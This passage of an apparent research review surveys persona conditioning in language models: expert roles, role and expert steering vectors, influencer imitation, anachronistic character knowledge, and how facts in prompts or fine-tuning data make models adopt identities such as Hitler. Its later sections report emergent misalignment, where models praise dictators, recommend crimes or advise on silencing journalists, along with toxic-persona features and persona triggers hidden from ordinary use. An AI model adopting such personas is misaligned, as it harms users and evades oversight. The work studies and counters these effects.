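| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Most similar role | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen by Gemini | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

Expert roles made the answers deeper but less clear, and left accuracy almost unchanged. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so the overall score changed little. The best-chosen role raised scores slightly when people wanted advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lowered them by a larger amount when people wanted a concept explained (4.32 against 4.44). Medicine and psychology gained about 0.06 points each, while the other four fields scored highest with no role.

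Some of this follows from the prompts, which Xiao and colleagues wrote to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology. The role-played answers were also longer, and judge models tend to score longer answers higher.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, addressed both problems and used newer models. They took real conversations in which a user had assigned a role, such as "analyze this as an experienced security engineer", and made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions included the same checkable instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or avoiding a certain word. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns. The table shows how scores changed with the role, in percentage points, for six of the eight models.

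| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |

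The gains in depth and procedure remained when Ji and colleagues compared answers of similar length and when judges from other model families rescored a sample of 200 pairs. Human raters also largely agreed with the main judge on these two measures. Claude's answers, however, gained no depth and became less complete.

The effect of an expert role on factual correctness is unclear, because whether it was positive or negative depended on which model acted as judge. Ji and colleagues also cite earlier tests that found small, unpredictable effects on accuracy, including those in *Playing Pretend* (2025), subtitled "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy".

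The drop in obedience to instructions is the largest and most consistent effect, and a program rather than a judge checked it. The odds that an answer satisfied every instruction were about an eighth as high with a role as without one, and adjusting for length made almost no difference. Compliance fell more for rules about an answer's content than for rules about its outer format. Ji and colleagues don't establish why. The increase in unsupported statistics, names and citations disappeared after the adjustment for length, so role-played answers seem to contain more of these mainly because they contain more detail.

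In one example, a user asked for a framework and Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the request included "as a data scientist", the model dealt with the shortage of positive cases, proposed a way to show clinicians why the program had flagged a patient, and warned that giving fluids aggressively can be dangerous after a brain injury. The judge's score for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. Since the warning about fluids comes from medicine rather than data science, the model seems to have used the role as a cue for how expert the answer should be, not which field to draw on.

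### Eight roles within a chain of reasoning

None of these tests measured what happens inside the models. Many professional roles lie close to the default Assistant in persona space, so a role like "analyst" may not move the model far. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied roles based on stages of problem solving instead of professions. They took eight roles from a theory of mathematical problem solving: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. The interpreter works out what the question means, the monitor tracks progress, and the arbiter commits to an answer.

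Researchers built a vector for each role from contrasting prompts, such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". They then had four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters reason in writing about questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. At each token, they measured a role's strength by how far the model's activation extended along that role's vector.

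The researchers call the eight resulting curves a polylogue. On average, the interpreter is strongest at the start and the arbiter at the end. The vectors overlap so much that, by the participation ratio, they span only about two to four independent directions, so the curves don't represent eight separate voices. The vectors also matched the text poorly. Another model labelled each paragraph with one of the roles, and for two of the four models studied, ranking the roles by strength predicted that label no better than ranking them by how common they were.

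Herrmann and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the curves whether an answer was correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered about 60% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be right about 60% of the time. The classifier was right 75% of the time with the role vectors, 75% with random vectors and 78% with the activation at the last token. For Phi-4-reasoning, the figures were 81%, 80% and 82%. Activations contain information about whether the model will be right, but little of that information depends on the roles, although they do provide a way to interpret the prediction.

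In the DeepSeek model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was high activity along the monitor vector at the final token. This could mean that a model still checking its work at the end usually hasn't found the right answer. But replies were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the classifier may instead have detected reasoning that was cut off before reaching an answer.

Finally, the researchers steered each model using the five features that best predicted its success. For example, if correct answers tended to have a strong interpreter vector in the opening paragraph, they added that vector there. The table shows accuracy on 504 new questions.

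| Model | Normal | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

Three of the four models improved, but Qwen's gain was about four questions, and the average over all four fell by nearly two points. Herrmann and colleagues report no significance tests and no steering with random vectors. They also chose the steering layer and strength using a different set of personas, which may have contributed to the failure in Phi-4.

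### Mixing expert vectors with a gate

Wang, Zhang and Chu (2026), in *FOCUS*, tried to improve answers in finance, law and medicine by giving the model a vector for each kind of expert and letting it choose the mixture. They worked with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Contrasting prompts gave them one vector per field and a fourth, v_g, for experts in general. They scaled v_g to length 1, which gives q_g, and removed its direction from each field's vector v_k:

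v′_k = v_k − (q_g · v_k) q_g

The vector q_k is v′_k scaled to length 1. It excludes what the field has in common with the general expert, but the vectors for two fields can still overlap.

A small network, the gate, then reads the output of the MLP layer at layer 20 and produces four positive weights that add up to 1. The model adds the weighted mixture to the residual stream:

r = α_g q_g + α_f q_f + α_l q_l + α_m q_m

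h_out = h_in + h_MLP + γr

The subscripts f, l and m stand for finance, law and medicine, and γ sets the strength, usually 2. If the weights for law and medicine are both 0.5 and the others are 0, the model receives an equal mixture of those two vectors. In the first stage of training, the researchers rewarded the gate for picking the field that matched each question's label. In the second, they added questions that cross fields and dropped this reward. The trained gate mostly chose the matching vector on single-field questions, as the first stage had trained it to do. On questions of medical ethics, it gave high weights to both medicine and law.

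The table compares the full system in Qwen with simpler methods on four of the 12 tests. Every figure is a percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No role | Expert prompt | Plain steering | Ordinary fine-tuning | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prediction | 50.7 | 48.6 | 44.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 |
| Professional medicine | 77.9 | 75.4 | 68.0 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Medical ethics | 73.2 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
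| Contract review | 58.2 | 58.0 | 52.5 | 81.1 | 83.2 |

An expert prompt did worse than no role on eight of the 12 tests and better on three. Simply adding an expert vector lowered all four scores shown here. FOCUS beat the unprompted model on every test, but where its gains were large, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. On contract review, fine-tuning accounts for about 23 of the 25 points gained. The remaining two are hard to attribute because the fine-tuned comparison model was trained on different data.

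Setting γ to 0 leaves the vectors out, which is the clearest test of their effect. Accuracy on professional medicine was then 77.8%, compared with 79.0% at the usual strength and 71.0% when γ was 10. That part of MMLU has 272 questions, so the vectors added about three correct answers at the usual strength. Skipping the step that separates each field from the general expert lowered scores by about 1 to 2 points on most tests.

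Hu and colleagues also built a gate, but theirs controls whether the model uses an expert's manner at all. They had Qwen2.5 7B answer its own questions with and without a role, kept the role-played answers that it judged better, and trained a small set of added weights to reproduce them. The gate switched these weights on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of prompts that tested safety. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, while the average score on a set of open-ended tasks rose from 7.56 to 7.76 out of 10.

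### Knowledge, retrieval or emphasis

The results best fit a change of style and emphasis, if emphasis includes which facts the model mentions. In the sepsis example, the model's weights contained information about the danger of fluids with or without a role, but the answer mentioned the danger only when the prompt assigned one. In that limited sense, a role can retrieve unused knowledge. A request for a detailed, specialist answer might retrieve it just as well, but neither Xiao and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues made that comparison.

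There is little evidence that a role helps a model reach correct answers it can't reach without one. To do that, the role would have to interact with the particular question, but in Xu's experiments on small models, the effects of role and task were roughly additive in the early layers. FOCUS isn't evidence that a prompt adds knowledge either, since its largest gains came with training, which changes the weights.

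A more direct test would be to train a probe to read the correct option from a model's activations, then apply it to questions that the model gets right only with an expert role. If the probe could find the answer even without the role, the role would have changed how the model used its knowledge. If it could find the answer only with the role, that would be evidence of better retrieval. Bai and colleagues found something close to the first pattern, except that the role hurt accuracy. Playing a historical figure made Llama less accurate on the dates of artworks, but the dates remained almost as easy to read from its activations.

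## Imitating influencers and other particular people

Training text contains many examples of people in a profession, but how much it contains about a particular person varies widely. It includes Charles Darwin's books and letters and more than a century of writing about him, so the prompt "You are Charles Darwin" is enough for a model to imitate his views and manner. If the person is an influencer with a mid-sized following, the name alone may be of almost no use, and a developer then has to describe the person in the prompt or train the model on the person's own writing.

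Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how much a famous name adds to a description by replacing the character's name with a placeholder in prompts that also contained a profile. On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark of 77 fictional characters, GPT-4o's score for staying true to the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 out of 5. The scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B hardly changed. The test probably understates how much a name adds, because Peng and Chen left other names in place, and a profile that lists Ron and Hermione as friends still identifies Harry Potter.

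Even a long description may not be enough for a model to imitate a little-known person accurately. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites 19 studies that gave models more than 500 survey answers from each participant. The models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.20 with the participants' responses. Training can work better than prompting. In blind conversations in *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), people thought they were talking to the real person 44% of the time when the system was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a searchable memory, compared with 25% for the best system that relied on prompts.

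### Building an influencer from old posts

*From Memory to Behavior* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt-based method for imitating influencers and tests it on six from CMoney Forum, a large online community of investors in Taiwan. The model has to write the influencer's reply to a follower's comment. Real replies average only 8 to 34 characters, depending on the influencer, and rarely require facts about the influencer's life. How the person tends to react to praise, questions or insults matters more.

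The dataset contains an average of 1,811 posts and 5,554 comment-reply pairs per influencer. The researchers built the personas from material dated January 2024 to July 2025 and tested each one on up to 150 pairs from the following two months.

Each persona starts with a profile of 50 to 100 words, based on the influencer's own description on the site. The method adds three collections of notes:

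- **Memory:** facts about the person and what they know.
- **Speaking style:** habits such as favourite phrases and emojis.
- **Reactions:** triplets of a situation, an internal state and a behaviour. These follow a 1995 theory by the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, in which a situation triggers thoughts and feelings that lead to behaviour.

A language model produces and uses the notes in four steps:

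1. It reads each post with its comments and replies, decides which of the three kinds of information they contain, and discards those that contain none.
2. It writes the notes and attaches the comments and replies that support them. For Influencer A, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 5,143 memory notes, 1,022 style notes and 749 triplets.
3. When a new comment arrives, a program converts it to an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The program then retrieves the three notes of each kind with the highest cosine similarity to the comment. For triplets, it compares the comment only with the situation.
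4. The model receives the profile, the post, the comment and the nine notes, and writes a reply.

In one example, a follower told Influencer A that she was beautiful both inside and out. The closest triplet was:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | A fan praises her hard work and says she proves that a woman can be both wise and beautiful |
| Internal state | She feels supported and jokes about her own shortcomings |
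| Behaviour | She replies in a relaxed, humorous tone |

The model's reply thanked the follower but joked about still having social anxiety. People who know the influencer confirmed that she rarely accepts compliments directly. But the evidence attached to this triplet is a reply that only refers the fan to an earlier post about trading, so the humour and the feeling of support seem to be guesses by the model that wrote the note. In a check of 50 triplets for another influencer, at least two of three raters found 94% of the triplets reasonable.

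### Scores and human ratings

GPT-4.1, which judged the replies, probably knew little about these influencers. Peng and colleagues therefore gave it the profile, the real reply and a selection of notes extracted from the test period. It assessed memory, style and reaction separately, listing the flaws in each reply and giving each flaw a severity v from 1 to 5. The score for one reply is

score = max(0, 100 − 5 Σ v)

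A reply with flaws of severity 2 and 4 would score 70. The table shows average scores for Influencers B to F when DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the replies.

| Information given to the model | Memory | Style | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 92.1 | 42.0 | 68.5 |
| Profile, with step-by-step reasoning | 92.2 | 43.9 | 69.8 |
| Profile and IMPersona's memory system, without fine-tuning | 91.6 | 45.5 | 71.1 |
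| Profile and nine similar past exchanges | 91.4 | 57.1 | 72.4 |
| Full method | 92.1 | 61.1 | 75.8 |

The full method also scored highest on style and reaction with Gemini 3 Flash, and for Influencer A on average across four models. But showing the model similar past exchanges accounts for about 15 of the 19 points gained on style and about half the gain on reaction. Memory scores are high throughout because few replies depend on facts.

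When the researchers removed the triplets for all six influencers, the style score fell from 61.6 to 57.8 and the reaction score from 76.0 to 73.4. Removing only the internal state lowered style by 1.3 points and reaction by 0.5, and neither drop was significant. Style may have fallen more than reaction without the triplets because they come with real replies as evidence, so removing them also removes examples of the influencer's writing. The researchers tested removing style notes only on fictional characters from CharacterEval, where it did no significant harm. They did not report a test without memory notes.

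Human raters did not confirm the full method's advantage over showing past exchanges. On 30 comments to Influencer F, they gave the full method 3.68 out of 5, past exchanges 3.67, and IMPersona's memory system 2.67. The sample may be too small to detect a modest difference. Still, the triplets are meant to improve reaction, and GPT-4.1's scores for reaction had a correlation of only 0.29 with human scores.

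The raters' difficulties suggest that a short reply may reveal little about its writer. All nine had worked with Influencer F for several years. As a quality check, they ranked the real reply and two generated ones for each of ten comments, and the researchers dropped anyone who ranked the real reply last more than 30% of the time. Only three raters passed, although random ranking without ties would put the real reply last a third of the time on average.

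One example shows what the method can add. When a follower accused Influencer A of hindsight, she told them not to read her posts. Given only her profile, the model wrote a reply defending her record, but with the full method it wrote a retort suggesting that the follower's losses would be a comfort.

Sarcasm caused some of the model's errors. When a follower remarked that anyone who picks 20 to 30 stocks a day is bound to get one right, the model treated this as sympathy and replied that the work was indeed tiring. Other mistakes are easy to trace. The model once replied to a simple thank-you with a question about whether some matter had been dealt with, and the researchers found the single note that caused it, which they could delete.

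### Fooling strangers and fooling friends

An imitation can sound like a person even when its content is wrong. For this reason, *EvolvingWorld* (2026) scores a character's knowledge and speaking style separately. It also checks whether the character would be recognisable with the name hidden.

People who know the imitated person are much harder to fool than strangers. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build imitations with Qwen2.5 7B. Seven friends and five strangers given only a basic profile ranked the volunteer's real answers alongside the imitations. The friends ranked the real answers first most often, while the strangers preferred some imitations to them. The best imitations combined fine-tuning on the messages with retrieving old ones. Fine-tuning mainly helped with the style of everyday chat, and retrieval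 mainly helped with opinions.

Wellyanto and colleagues found a similar gap between style and substance when they built an imitation of a member of their team. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, his personality scores, a short autobiography and relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. His friends then chatted with two unnamed participants and chose which one was him. They picked the model over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 games and over the man himself in 7 of 20, but neither result is distinguishable from chance.

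The friends' comments are more informative. The model overused his emojis and favourite phrases, and it didn't push back when someone called it incompetent. The real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and one of the friends had been to a bachelor party, but the model didn't take up the reference. This may be partly due to the prompt, which included an instruction to stay on topic.

Even style is hard to copy from a few samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested models on more than 400 everyday authors and found that the models still struggled to imitate them. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) notes that software can catch imitations that readers may miss. It cites a study by Zeng and Nini in which programs that verify authorship rejected GPT-4o's imitations.

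### Knowledge the character could not have

Models often struggle to imitate well-known characters because they know things the characters wouldn't. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. It asked models whether a character knew of something from a later period or another fictional world, then separately asked a factual question about it, which the models should have declined to answer. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit of the character's knowledge 87% of the time but declined the factual question only 45% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 94% and 64%. The factual questions were multiple choice, which may have encouraged the models to treat them as a quiz.

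The gap between recognising a limit and respecting it was larger for characters from Spain (59%) and from Britain and the United States (50%) than for those from Indonesia (40%) and Korea (39%). Han and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble staying within these limits when they know more about a character. If so, the same training text that helps a model evoke a character also makes it harder to keep the character within its limits. This is tentative because there were only eight characters per region.

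A model can also use information from the prompt that the character never received. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes in which, for example, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. A companion then asks what the speakers said. Zhang paired each scene with a version that hid a different object in a different place, and measured

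net use = replies naming the hidden fact − replies naming the other version's fact

both as percentages, so that lucky guesses cancel out. Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived.

Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt listed only the languages the character knew, but fell to 3 with more reasoning. Whether a model avoids the mistake can also depend on irrelevant details. In one set of scenes, changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma 4 31B from 0 to 62 points. The reliable solution was to give the model only what the character could observe.

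Prompting cannot remove facts already in a model's weights. Bai and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B each historical figure's year of death and told it not to answer questions about later events. Its refusal rate on those questions rose by 75.5 percentage points, but its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell by a further 6.5 points. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) concludes that only training from scratch on period text is sure to avoid anachronism. Its example, GPT-1914, is a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 and is less fluent than modern models.

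### The right moment in the story

A fictional character's knowledge also depends on the point in the plot. *TimeChara* (2024) introduced a test for this. In its example of a mistake, a fifth-year Harry Potter mentions his future wife, Ginny Weasley. Newer systems still make such mistakes. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a model narrating *Toy Story* named Buzz Lightyear before any of the toys had met him.

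Retrieval can make the problem worse. *Living the Novel* (2025) explains that a model trained on a character's voice sounds authentic but invents events, while an ordinary search of the whole book retrieves spoilers.

Characters' values change too. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models by putting the same question to a character at different points in a novel. For example, when a former bully asks for help, Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and agree later. Across 25 characters from five books, all six models did best when the prompt described how the character had changed up to the current chapter. They scored 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100 higher than with the next best type of prompt. The alternatives included chapter summaries and retrieved passages. Some of this advantage may come from the study's design, because the same automated process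 produced both the descriptions of change and the reference answers.

### No activation data on named influencers

No published study appears to have measured the activations of a model playing a named influencer. Peng and colleagues accessed models through online services and examined only their replies. *The Assistant Axis* includes a vector for the generic role "influencer", but that vector can't show how a model represents a particular influencer. The closest evidence comes from research on famous people, including work on neurons that respond to individual names and Bai and colleagues' probes of models playing historical figures.

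Researchers therefore don't know whether a detailed description produces the same kind of internal state as a famous name. They could test this by having a model play Darwin, first from his name alone and then from a description that doesn't name him, and comparing the activations during the replies. For an influencer, they could compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the influencer's posts.

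## How a model infers a character it was never told to play

A prompt or a set of fine-tuning examples can point to a particular person without naming them or asking the model to play anyone. Readers can often work out who is speaking from a few remarks, and a network trained to predict text learns to do the same.

### Clues in the prompt

In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, written as earlier questions and answers in the conversation. In one, the answer to "Where were you born?" was Austria, near the German border. They then asked five questions about the model's identity, such as its name and year of birth, and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations.

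With about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it almost always did. A judge model also scored the unrelated answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and the average fell from about 92 to 53. The size of this drop is uncertain because the same write-up also reports alignment of 20% to 30% with 32 facts. On a wider set of 38 questions, the average fell only from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona barely changed the answers to many questions about AI and society. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to 70 to 80.

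In a follow-up with nine personas and 13 models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that models reached the halfway point after 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted the identities of harmless figures with almost no misaligned answers, but gave misaligned answers up to 80% of the time when the figures were harmful. Misalignment therefore depends on whom the facts describe and doesn't result from a series of personal questions alone.

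### Why a few facts make such a difference

As the number of facts grows, the share of answers given as Hitler follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Updating on evidence would produce this shape. By Bayes' rule, each independent fact multiplies the odds of a hypothesis:

new odds = old odds × P(fact | hypothesis true) / P(fact | hypothesis false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each fact multiplies the odds that the speaker is Hitler by ten. Six facts then multiply the odds by a million, so the odds must start at one to a million to be even afterward.

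| Facts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Every fact has the same effect on the odds, but almost all the visible change happens between the fourth and the eighth.

Real evidence adds up more slowly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed the formula that Berczi and colleagues fitted to their curve:

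log(odds) = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples and γ is the weight of the evidence. The number α sets how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. If α is 0, every example counts equally, and if it is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. The last term is the effect of steering at strength m.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it up to 128 yes/no answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how often it answered the next question the same way. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data left out of the fit. The steering results are a stricter test of updating than the S-shaped curve, which is weak evidence alone because many processes produce one and the formula has four adjustable numbers. Steering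 towards the persona shifted the whole curve, so the model needed fewer examples, and the formula predicted the crossover points with a correlation of 0.97.

A similar change occurs inside the network. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes Llama 3.1 8B's activations as mixtures of vectors for several personas. As statements by a psychopath accumulated in the prompt, the weight on the psychopath vector at layer 6 rose from 0.33 to 0.95. The paper reports results from the layer where the personas were furthest apart, so other layers would show a weaker effect.

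### Working out who it is and playing the part

These results don't show that Llama takes itself to be Hitler, since a model that treated the prompt as a quiz about a mystery person would give the same name and birthplace. When a reader tried a similar prompt with 15 facts, Llama sometimes remarked that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that adopting a persona from facts in a prompt is "largely role-play". They still consider it related to the persona selection model, because many models take on the figure's characteristic behaviour as well as the name.

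The later paper *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of turning GPT-4.1 into Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The model introduced itself as Voldemort whether the method was facts in the prompt, fine-tuning or a two-sentence system prompt. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version based on facts in the prompt refused to answer, while the other two gave advice. Models that claim the same identity can therefore behave very differently. The system prompt produced at least as strong an identity as fine-tuning did, so a model can take on a strong persona without any change to its weights.

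Models also differ in how readily they accept a persona. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model adopts an identity, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 with the system prompt and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. The Marie Curie persona, a harmless control, scored high for identity and showed no shift in values, but the values test mostly measures movement towards harm and would miss other changes. The scores also depend on how the questions are worded. The Voldemort persona explained away its knowledge of modern things in character 94% of the time when the question invited such an explanation, and 55% when the question was open-ended.

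### Clues in the training data

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), working mainly with GPT-4.1, put the clues in fine-tuning data instead. One dataset had 90 questions and answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single answer was harmful or enough to identify him. After training, the model behaved like Hitler and gave misaligned answers on other subjects.

Berczi and colleagues repeated this training. Their model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five. They then tried to reverse the change by including in the prompt answers where the assistant says it is an AI. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes but only 14% after five. In terms of the formula, fine-tuning seems to change the starting odds, and longer training seems to make that change harder to reverse with a prompt.

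Betley and colleagues' other datasets were not about a person. In one, all 208 examples asked for the name of a bird species, and the answers used 19th-century names that are no longer in use. After three passes through the data, the model behaved as if it were living in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states. Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model behave as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes led to pro-Israel answers on politics, and strengthened sparse autoencoder features for Israel in general but not for Israeli food.

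Betley and colleagues call this weird generalization. General damage from fine-tuning can't easily explain it, because each dataset changed the model in a way that matched the dataset's content. Training can also tie such a persona to a particular signal in the prompt, so that the persona doesn't appear in ordinary use.

Their explanation compares three hypotheses about who produced the bird names, D:

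P(D | 19th-century speaker) ≈ P(D | modern speaker who uses old bird names) ≫ P(D | ordinary modern assistant)

The data are strong evidence against the third hypothesis but can't separate the first two, so the choice between those depends on which was more probable beforehand. Pretraining text contains many people from the 19th century and probably nobody who is from that century only when naming birds, so the network should already have a better representation of the first kind of person. A short training run on few examples also gives it little opportunity to learn a new representation. Betley and colleagues warn that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results and can't predict what a new dataset will do.

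This account doesn't easily explain one result. When Berczi and colleagues put the bird names, German cities or Israeli dishes in a prompt, up to 90 examples left the model's persona essentially unchanged. They suggest that a prompt works only if the clues point to a coherent, well-known character. But fine-tuning on the same bird names does change GPT-4.1's persona, so the model must have some representation of a 19th-century speaker. Another possibility is that a prompt favours the narrow reading, since a user who lists old bird names probably just wants another one.

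In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) doubt that this kind of training produces a character. They found that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Hitler facts was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. A model that had adopted his identity should treat the user as somebody else. The training may instead have made the model likely to talk about Hitler in any answer.

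The researchers also asked several fine-tuned models 175 clear questions 20 times each and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions. A model scores 1 if all its answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06, and the fine-tuned ones scored about 1.1 to 2.3 times as high. Adding ordinary examples to the training data returned the score to normal in the models where the researchers tried it.

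### Emergent misalignment

Research on weird generalization grew out of an earlier experiment by Betley and different co-authors. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the training data never mentioned the flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

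This is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues now see as one case of weird generalization. It fits the persona selection model, in which training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is. The effect may not require training. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that putting harmful examples on a narrow topic in a prompt led Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

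The best-known evidence for a character inside the network comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, or on insecure code. All became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on good advice or secure code did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

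To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then narrowed down the features in three steps:

1. They ran the models on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while the text stayed coherent.
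3. They read the passages on which the ten were most active.

The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that assign a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

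Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire, and different features produced different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature, for example, led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model, so the results fit a mixture of personas better than a single malicious one.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A reward contains much less information than a written example, so the model probably drew on a character it already represented. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on only about 120 examples of secure code brought it almost back to normal.

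Part of the effect may come from the model losing its Assistant character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active after the bad training, and that strengthening them again makes the model behave well. Many of the features that best restored good behavior caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model.

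### Tests of the persona explanation

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reproduced much of this in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Training on bad data strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation and weakened those for refusal and the assistant's identity. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one jailbreak feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the selected features had any such effect, but randomly chosen features had almost none.

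They then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features. The features were most active on stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. This fits the idea that the model is learning who the Assistant is, because a story about a villain doesn't present the villain as the Assistant. Text written by a model could also have a stronger effect for some other reason.

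*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for the character in Qwen2.5 14B before any bad training. The model was given identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The directions of this difference in four unrelated fields overlapped heavily. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions did not reduce them. Adding them to the original model's activations made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

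The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked the learning itself and not just kept the behaviour from generalising. The security-course control failed in this smaller model, where copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and copies trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

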